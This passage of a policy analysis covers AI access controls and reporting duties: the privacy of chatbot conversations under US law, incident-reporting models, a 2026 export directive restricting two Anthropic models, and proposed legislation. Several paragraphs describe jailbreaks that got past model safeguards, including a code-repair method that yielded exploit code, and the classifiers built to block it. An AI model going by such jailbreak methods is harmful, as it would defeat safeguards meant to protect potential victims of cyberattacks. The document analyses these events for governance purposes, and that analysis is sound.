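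Banks have a stricter duty, since regulators fine them for failing to notice suspicious transactions. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s help explain why American law can demand this. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. De Mello Barreto identifies three features of the Act that mattered: the government needed legal process to access the records directly, the duties covered particular categories of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips because the customer had voluntarily given them to the bank. This became known as the third-party doctrine.

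Applied literally, the doctrine would leave almost everything people type into a chatbot unprotected, because they send it to a company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to seven days of records showing where a suspect's phone had been. Those records revealed far more about a person's life than cheques do. The suspect also hadn't shared them in any ordinary sense, since phones produce them automatically and people can hardly live without one.

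In 2025, de Mello Barreto argued that AI conversations resembled these location records in how much they reveal and how many people they cover. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people type prompts deliberately rather than automatically. A court might therefore decide that users choose to share their conversations, as bank customers choose to hand over their cheques.

That weak point matters less since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had made Google identify phones near the scene, using records from a location service that users had to switch on. The government argued that switching it on was a voluntary choice. The Court disagreed, reasoning that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some such choice and that they don't give up their privacy by making it. It also compared the location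 records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

A saved conversation with a chatbot looks much more like an email or a document than a deposit slip. But the Court didn't rule on chatbots, and it distinguished *Miller* without overturning it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published in May, found that no federal court appeared to have decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, including search terms. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to a contrary decision from before *Chatrie*, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which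 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

If courts protect chatbot conversations, Congress couldn't safely copy the bank system. Banks can report a customer's transactions to the government without a judge's approval, in large part because of *Miller*. A law that compelled AI companies to search for suspicious prompts and send them to the government would probably need a different justification. Getting a warrant for each report wouldn't be practical, because a warrant requires a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Courts don't reduce that standard to a percentage, but if only one in 1,000 alerts is genuine, an alert without other evidence would surely fall short.

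Investigators who already have a lead can use a warrant. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 child exploitation case in which a suspect, known only by an online username, told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had asked this question. This resembles the system police use to ask banks whether a suspect has an account, except that here the police had a prompt instead of a name. The validity of such warrants is unsettled because *Chatrie* left open how specific a search of everyone's records has to be.

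A duty to report without a duty to search is legally safer, but it gives companies a reason not to look. Suppose scanning conversations would turn up 400 reportable cases a year, each costing $1,000 to handle, and the company expects to mishandle one of them and pay $5 million in damages. Scanning would add $5.4 million to its costs. A rival that didn't scan would have nothing to report and avoid both expenses.

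As an example of what can follow, De Mello Barreto cites Meta, which reports abuse material on public Facebook feeds but can't see WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted. AI companies could similarly avoid seeing conversations by moving models onto users' devices, or by using methods still in development that compute on encrypted text. Arrangements in which business customers hold their own conversation records are already a step in this direction. But companies also have their own reasons to keep monitoring conversations, including the growing number of lawsuits that accuse them of failing to stop violence.

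The Canadian and NYU proposals try to avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish their reporting policies, which makes it harder for them to ignore warning signs unnoticed. The Canadian government says its bill wouldn't require companies to monitor proactively for all harmful content, but the bill's crisis duty would still require some monitoring, because a chatbot can't interrupt someone who threatens violence unless software checks what users write. Several American states have laws with a similar effect for suicidal users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. Such duties allow the company to respond to the user without sending the conversation to the government, which avoids the most serious constitutional question.

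De Mello Barreto suggests that a stronger American scheme include limits that the Bank Secrecy Act lacks. Software would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, companies couldn't send unflagged conversations in bulk, and they would delete data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Police couldn't use what they received to pursue other crimes, and people whose data was misused could sue. These limits would make the scheme easier to defend in court. The narrow search would also reduce false alarms, because fewer innocent conversations resemble requests to build a biological weapon than resemble talk of violence in general.

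### Reports about products instead of people

Drug regulators and air-safety authorities, by contrast, collect reports to find out what went wrong with a product or a flight. Ansari discusses both as alternatives to the financial model and concludes that none of the three fits AI exactly.

Drug safety reporting focuses on how a medicine affects patients once it is in use. Most reports describe minor problems, and the regulator looks for the few that suggest a severe one. Ansari sees two advantages in a similar reporting system for AI. It would track what models can do in actual use, which may differ from what they did in tests before release, and a regulator could run it instead of relying on the company whose product is at fault. If doctors in three hospitals reported that a chatbot had given the same dangerous advice about a dose, the regulator could notice the pattern before the developer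 admitted to it.

Aviation's main lesson is to keep accident investigators separate from operators and regulators. Airlines operate the planes, regulators set the rules, and separate bodies investigate accidents. Ansari argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. He also cites research recommending that the EU separate AI incident reporting from legal liability, as aviation does, so that people can admit mistakes without supplying evidence against themselves. Banks have immunity for reporting their customers, but that gives them no reason to report their own failures.

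Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak that defeats the safeguards on three companies' models. A bank-style report would name the user, while an aviation-style report would describe the method, the models affected and the fix, so the other companies could act on it without learning who the user was. This would also largely avoid the base-rate problem, because the company would be reporting a failure it had confirmed instead of guessing at someone's intentions. But the report would do nothing to stop that user, who might already have the answer, so the company would still need to report a threat to a particular person to the police.

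Reports of this kind have fairly broad support in the United States. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a national database of AI incidents, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists several research organisations that also favour one. The Federation of American Scientists, one of these organisations, notes that the OECD and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative already catalogue incidents, but considers their collections better suited to public accountability than to government use. De Mello Barreto points out that the Collaborative relies on media reports, and that attempts a company has blocked rarely appear in the press. Companies have records of these attempts, and usually only they can say how close one came to succeeding.

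## Access duties that governments have already imposed

Providers that must report dangerous users can still decide who may use their models. In June 2026 the US government took over that decision for Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic could comply only by shutting them off for everyone.

### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign person use either model, including people in the United States and its own foreign employees.

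In export law, a foreign person is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Providers rarely record nationality. A Canadian nurse working in Ohio may have an American address, bank card and phone number, and her requests come from an American network. A passport check would identify her as Canadian, but it would also exclude a French citizen with a green card, whom the order didn't cover. An ordinary American driving licence doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen.

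Business accounts are harder still, because the provider knows the organisation but not its employees. In the earlier example of the contract app, Anthropic would have had to ask the software company, which would have had to ask each law firm about its lawyers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

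### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises both positions. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

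Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much milder method, in which the user essentially asks the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The method had found some vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

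Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Commerce has published no evaluation to compare with it. But if the tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese model. The government's best argument is that someone who finds one gap in the safeguards may find a larger one, and Anthropic itself says the unguarded model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. That was a reason to act quickly, but a poor reason to act only against foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same gap. However, export law gave Commerce no power over Americans at home.

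Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026), referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

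### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

The list made the order workable because Anthropic no longer had to know anyone's nationality, only which organisation an account belonged to, which it records for every API request. This suited Mythos 5, which had few users, all of whom Anthropic had already chosen, but it couldn't have restored the general public's access to Fable 5.

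Fable 5 became available again because Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, but the wider group of Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5.

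Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. Anthropic's published account mentions no nationality check, and the new classifier treats requests from abroad the same as requests from within the United States. After 18 days, a limit on what anyone could do with the model had replaced the restriction on who could use it.

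### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

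Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent similar private letters to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters usually concern particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person, so a Canadian nurse needed the same licence as a Russian military intelligence officer.

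It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that letting a foreign customer use cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found the opinions still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

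A separate rule on "deemed exports" treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer from India who works directly with Anthropic's weights probably receives technology in this sense. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user does not, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code.

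Commerce might answer that access amounts to release because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Most programs reach customers as object code, the form that a machine runs, and a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from it. The rules on deemed exports nevertheless exclude object code. The comparison is a good one, although the distillation campaigns described earlier show that copying a model can be worth the effort. Those campaigns took very large numbers of exchanges, so they might justify controls on customers who buy answers in bulk, but hardly on someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

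Rozenshtein, who considered the order's legal basis at least plausible, suggests another theory. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover some of a model's answers, such as a working exploit. But Commerce had named the two models rather than any kind of answer, so the order also covered answers that could not qualify, such as a summary of a contract. To justify a complete ban under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

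Sanctions law wouldn't have been a safer choice. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government, asking a federal court in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was dismissed after Anthropic's foreign customers got their access back. The court never decided whether using a model is an export, and Commerce can still make that claim about another company.

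Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had asked for the reasoning behind the order while the models were still off. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contained their 12 questions for Lutnick. They asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency steps that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technology, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. A developer would need those answers to predict whether its own model might face a similar order.

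### Other measures on access

Most other measures on access avoid nationality. The table gives the attribute that each one depends on. The June directive appears for comparison.

| Measure and status | What it depends on | Who must act | Do existing systems record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce directive, 12 to 30 June 2026 | The user's nationality and immigration status | Anthropic | No, for most users |
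| Executive order of June 2026, voluntary | The model's capabilities, and whether an early user is a "trusted partner" | Developers and federal officials | Developers test capabilities and keep lists of approved organisations |
| White House Accord of September 2026, voluntary | Whether the company signed | Six companies | Yes, but the commitments concern no attribute of users |
| US cloud customer-identification rule, proposed in 2024 | Whether a customer is foreign, who owns it, and whether it is training a large model | Cloud companies and their resellers | Names and payments, yes; owners and purpose, mostly no |
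| Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House in January 2026 | Whether a foreign user reaches a controlled item remotely | Whoever later rules name | Location, roughly; nationality, rarely |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | Training computation, and the developer's revenue and spending | Developers and the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, in the developer's own records |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Training computation and the model's risks | Developers | Computation, yes; risks only after testing |
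| California's SB 53, in force | Training computation, revenue and the developer's own promises | Developers | Yes |
| China's real-name rules, in force | The user's legal identity | The company offering the service | Yes, usually through a phone number |

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence for new models.

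The pressure to take part grew after 12 June. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that his bureau could restrict the spread of models from any company that ignored the order's framework, S&P Global reported.

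The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. That fairly describes the incentives, since a developer with customers around the world risks losing all of them if it refuses a voluntary request and receives a letter like Anthropic's. The government's legal position is weaker than it would be under a true licensing system, because the threat depends on an untested reading of export law that a developer could challenge in court. But few companies would want to keep their best model off the market during the case.

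The White House hasn't published the framework, so it is hard to judge. The administration finished it in early August after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints that followed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release the framework.

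The secrecy matters most for the trusted partners. A developer's system can easily record which organisations are approved, but the fairness of the list depends on the criteria used to choose them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that grants early access to one political party's national committee and refuses the other's. Without published criteria, an organisation left off the list can't show that officials treated it differently from one that was let in.

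The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

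None of these commitments specifies who may use a model. They could still affect access if a company counts identity checks or account monitoring among its technical controls, because an auditor could then examine whether those work. Such audits would be useful, since outsiders know little about how well the companies' access controls perform. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and the auditors have no binding deadline. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to other companies' models through their clouds, aren't among the six companies.

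### Foreign customers of cloud companies

The US government has wanted cloud companies to identify their foreign customers since before the current generation of AI. In January 2021, after Russian-linked hackers broke into government networks in the SolarWinds attack, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring this. The effort stalled, and the Biden administration later revived it to find out who was renting chips to train powerful models and so close the gap that had worried Egan and Heim.

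*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The rule would require cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, phone number and IP addresses, and to identify the customer's ultimate owners. When a foreign customer trained a large AI model, the cloud company would have to report the expected amount of computation, the start and end dates, and the customer's security practices, including any past breaches. The rule would also cover resellers. Commerce could order a company to close a foreign customer's account or refuse to open one. The department planned to issue final rules by the end of 2024 but did not.

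Cloud companies already collect many of the basic details. They can also see that a customer is using thousands of chips, but they would probably have to rely on unverified information from the customer for the rest of a training report. Allison and Triolo doubted that the reports would be enough for officials to judge the risk.

A rule limited to foreigners also burdens everyone else, because a cloud company can't tell which of its customers are foreign until it has asked all of them. A small business in Ohio would have to prove that it wasn't covered. The proposal's reporting duty concerned training, but an attack like the one on AISI's simulated network uses a finished model. A foreign customer who rented a few chips to run a finished open-weight model would have to give a name but wouldn't appear in a report.

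The Remote Access Security Act would go further by amending the 2018 export law to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and Mayer Brown described it as still pending at the end of June. Critics of the letter to Anthropic treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed, since Congress would not need to grant a power that already existed. Their argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power.

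The bill would settle much of the legal argument without solving Anthropic's practical problem. A rule based on each user's nationality would again require information that providers don't have. BIS could instead base the rule on something providers record, such as the country where a business customer has its headquarters. Anthropic's own ban on companies under Chinese control works roughly this way. That rule would not cover a foreigner who uses an American employer's account, which is also how most harmless foreign employees use these models.

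### Duties that fall on developers

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would replace improvised orders with a defined power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer would get a quick hearing where the government would have to prove its case, and breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Obernolte and one of the bill's co-sponsors, Scott Franklin, had both signed the letter to Lutnick.

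On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would not have met that test, because it yielded only a few minor vulnerabilities that other models could also find, not harm on the scale of 50 deaths. The bill would make this the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary might argue that export controls are a separate matter and use them anyway.

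The bill's other duties depend on size. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and notify the government of serious incidents within 72 hours, and those with large revenues and budgets would have heavier duties. The figures that determine which duties apply are all in developers' own accounts. The larger developers would also have to disclose their owners in a federal registry, but the bill doesn't require comparable disclosures about their customers.

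European law also puts the duty on the developer. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, a company whose model passes the AI Act's training threshold must follow the Act's safety rules if it deploys the model in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules in August 2026.

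The Code mentions staged access, including an API open only to vetted users, as one way a developer might reduce a serious risk, but doesn't require it. A developer may sell to anyone if filters alone keep the risk acceptable, and a developer that chooses vetting decides what to check. This flexibility avoids the mistake of 12 June, because no company has to check an attribute that its systems can't record. It also lets two developers of equally dangerous models set very different standards for their users.

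California takes a similar approach with stronger enforcement. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework promises that only vetted organisations will get a model with certain hacking abilities, selling it to others violates state law. The law's strictness therefore depends on the framework, and if a company never promised to vet customers, the law does not require it to do so.

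### Real names in China

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that the public uses every day, including software for generating text, images and dialogue. A company that offers such a service must verify each user's real identity, using a mobile phone number, a national ID number, an organisation's registration code or the state's online identity system. It may not let unverified users publish content through the service.

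China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required providers to collect users' real identities. The final rules, in force since August 2023, omit this requirement, but services that also count as deep synthesis still have to verify their users' identities.

A phone number is enough to identify a user in China because phone companies there must register the buyer's identity. The AI company sends a code to the phone, as AWS does, and the authorities can trace the number to a person. A prepaid American number may not be traceable to anyone. Chinese providers can therefore comply at little cost, using a system that most of them needed anyway.

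Users bear more of the burden. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about a protest or an illness may decide not to, knowing that the question can be connected to their name. A verified user can still lend or sell an account, but a real name gives investigators somewhere to start after a crime. A court or legislature in a country with stronger privacy protections would probably want a better reason than that for requiring every chatbot user to give a name.

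## Can commercial limits carry public obligations?

A public obligation, as used here, is a duty that a company owes to the public and that someone other than the company sets. Outsiders can check whether the company meets it, and the people it affects can appeal. A shop's duty not to sell alcohol to children is one example. The legislature chose the age, inspectors can send a teenager to test the shop, and the shopkeeper can challenge a fine in court. If the shop also limits each customer to two cartons of eggs, that is a house rule, which it can drop at any time.

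Most of the access controls described so far are rules that companies set and can change themselves. OpenAI could replace its usage tiers in October 2026 without anyone's permission. California's SB 53 comes closer to an obligation, because the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer still writes the framework. The June directive against Anthropic came from outside the company, but Commerce published no standard for checking the directive, and users could not appeal.

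### Six premises

The argument that existing controls could carry a public obligation has six premises:

1. The provider can observe whatever the duty depends on.
2. The provider can act in time.
3. The provider will act even when this costs it revenue.
4. An outsider can check what the provider did.
5. Users can't easily avoid the control by switching to another provider or an open-weight model.
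6. The provider can give a hearing to the people it refuses.

If all six conditions hold for a particular duty, a legislature could attach it to systems that providers already run. If one fails, the remedy depends on which one it is. A law can use fines to make an unwilling provider act, and it can create inspections and a right of appeal. It can do much less about a substitute model that anyone can download. Missing information can be partly remedied, because a provider can collect more about its customers, though this reduces their privacy. Ansari's readiness ratings cover the technology for observing, acting and checking, but not a provider's willingness to use it against a valuable customer.

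### Four possible duties

The table applies the premises to four duties that a government might impose.

| Premise | Report the largest users | Cap use of one model | Refuse a class of persons | Guarantee access to all who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Yes, by account | Yes, by account | Not if the class is a nationality | Mostly, from documents |
| Act in time | Yes | Yes | Not at short notice | Only with spare capacity |
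| Act against revenue | Probably, if rivals must too | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful for rivals and poor customers |
| Outside check | Yes, against invoices | Yes, with logs and test accounts | Only with identity records | Only with records of refusals |
| Hard to avoid | No | No | No | Yes for users, no for the provider |
| Hearing | Little needed | Needed for exceptions | Needed, mostly missing | Needed, mostly missing |

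Suppose a law required providers to report, every three months, each customer that had spent more than $1 million. Providers already have the invoices, and an auditor could compare the reports with the provider's revenue. If the law covered all providers, customers couldn't avoid being reported by switching to a more discreet one. Customers wouldn't lose access by being named in a report, so the only procedure they would need is a way to correct errors.

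This duty fails because companies can avoid it. A company that spent $900,000 with each of five providers would buy $4.5 million of inference and appear in no report. To catch it, providers would have to report smaller customers too, with something like a company registration number so that the government could add up the totals. The reports would still miss a company running an open-weight model on its own chips, and some of the largest customers in them would be routers and apps that serve other people. The reports would show the government fairly well which businesses buy the most AI, but they wouldn't identify an attacker who spends $168.

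A cap on one model is just as easy to operate and even easier to avoid. Suppose each customer could generate at most a billion output tokens a month, or $40,000 worth, with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's software already counts tokens and refuses requests at a limit, and an inspector could test the cap by opening an account and trying to exceed it. But Anthropic sells the model directly and through three cloud platforms, so a customer could collect four allowances unless the companies combined their counts. Customers could also get more tokens through extra accounts or a reseller, and those who didn't need that particular model could use a similar one from another company.

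A rule about one model also becomes outdated when developers change how they build models. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill covering models above a threshold of training computation. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, which was much smaller than the leading models and almost certainly below the threshold, yet beat many of them at coding. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives this example and proposes placing duties on large developers instead, such as those whose annual spending on AI research passes a set amount.

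Basing duties on a developer's research spending would stop it from escaping them by releasing a new model, and the figure is in its accounts. But a company that only hosts open-weight models may spend nothing on research, so a government that wanted to control access would need a separate rule for hosts.

Whether a provider can refuse a class of people depends on how the government defines the class. Anthropic couldn't identify foreigners in June, but two weeks later it could admit the organisations on Commerce's list. Providers can therefore apply a rule based on something they record, such as the location of a company's headquarters, but such a rule also excludes the company's employees of other nationalities.

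A rule that excludes a class of people can also exclude some whose help the government needs. Rozenshtein points out that export controls on a model's weights could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model they would have to repair. Such a rule also limits what a customer can contest at a hearing. A customer banned for misuse can dispute what happened, but one refused for being Canadian can dispute only their nationality. Anyone who thinks the rule itself is unfair needs a court that can review it, because the provider can't change the law.

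Guaranteed access reverses most of these problems. Suppose every water utility that met published security standards had a right to the strongest defensive model within 30 days. Utilities would have no reason to get around this rule, but the provider might get around it by raising the price or withdrawing the model. The provider would also have little commercial reason to serve a small utility that needs a lot of support, or a competitor that wants to study the product.

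A law could deal with much of this by setting a maximum price, requiring written reasons for refusals and sending appeals to someone outside the company. Capacity is harder to legislate for, since ordinary rate limits don't guarantee a minimum amount of computing, and Anthropic's reviews for its Red Team tier already take longer than its two-week target. A duty to admit everyone who qualifies on paper would also stop providers from refusing applicants over doubts they can't document. That would remove a safeguard, because much of what providers know about applicants' security comes from the applicants' own statements.

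### Revenue and rivals

Providers earn more when customers use more, so enforcing rules against a large customer is expensive. A provider that cares only about its own finances would close an account when p × L is greater than M, where p is the chance that the customer is misusing the model, L is what the misuse would cost the provider, and M is the profit it would lose by closing the account.

Suppose misuse would cost the provider $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. A customer who spends up to OpenAI's $200,000 monthly limit might bring in $1.2 million in profit a year, assuming a 50% margin, so the provider would close the account only if it thought misuse was at least 12% likely. For a customer at the $500 limit, the yearly profit is $3,000 and the threshold is 0.03%. The provider would therefore tolerate a probability of misuse 400 times as high from the larger customer, even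 though both could do the same damage.

A fine that raised L to $1 billion would lower the threshold to 0.12% for the large customer and to three in a million for the small one. The provider would then close almost any small account that set off an alarm, much as banks facing penalties drop whole groups of customers. Heavy fines can therefore make a provider act against its revenue, but they also make a right to a hearing more important.

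Actual providers have mixed motives. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and refuses customers under Chinese control, and both decisions presumably cost it money. But it also relaxed its data retention rule after business customers objected, and OpenAI dropped its waiting periods for higher tiers. A company's leaders may accept a large, public loss for safety and still leave enforcement staff under pressure to keep a valuable account open.

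The best-documented enforcement is against distillation, but this is weak evidence that providers would enforce a public duty. Copying a model hurts its provider directly, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to find and close thousands of accounts, regardless of the danger to anyone else. The public also has an interest in preventing copying, because a copied model may have the original's hacking abilities without its safeguards. But the two interests don't always coincide. If a university trained a small model on Claude's answers to sort hospital appointments, Anthropic might object even though the public would have little to fear.

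A government that banned distillation by law without making this distinction would protect established companies from competition. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) warns against AI rules that lock in the advantages of a few incumbents and their investors. A narrower law could require providers to stop and report the copying of specified dangerous abilities, and leave other copying to contracts and ordinary courts.

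### Appeals and explanations

The companies' terms include some ways to appeal, such as Anthropic's form for banned accounts, but none of those described earlier lets a banned user have someone independent of the company decide the appeal.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that stores information for its users (a hosting service) must give reasons when it suspends someone for illegal content or a breach of its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, whether software was involved and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms that spread users' content to the public must also run a free complaints system in which software can't decide alone. Their users can take a dispute to a certified outside body.

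A chatbot that saves conversations arguably counts as a hosting service. But private conversations don't reach the public, so the right to go to an outside body probably doesn't cover them. An API that stores nothing may fall outside the Act altogether.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision under a contract, the person can demand human review and contest the result. A freelancer who loses the API behind their only product has a reasonable claim to this protection. Someone who used a chatbot for recipes has a weak claim, and a company has none, because the regulation protects only individuals.

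A case about a phone contract suggests how an AI provider could explain a ban without teaching attackers to avoid detection. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An AI provider could likewise give a banned user the general reason and show an outside reviewer the exact signals that led to the ban.

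Appeals wouldn't cost a large provider much. Suppose it closes 100,000 accounts a month and 5% of their owners appeal. If each appeal takes half an hour, the 5,000 appeals would require 2,500 hours of work a month, or about 17 full-time staff. Operators of fake accounts might file large numbers of appeals, so the provider could require proof of identity before it hears an appeal. People appealing a failed identity check would need another way to appeal.

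### A state agency

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a public regulator with strong powers. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, quoted by Coin Insider, compares frontier models to aeroplanes. Under his proposal, models above a computing threshold would have to pass outside audits on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

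A government agency has the best claim to set duties and hear appeals. It can inspect a company without an invitation, which neither METR nor Britain's AISI can do, and it can use fines to make a provider follow rules that reduce the provider's revenue. People who disagree with the agency can go to court or vote for a different government. It also doesn't depend on the companies for its budget.

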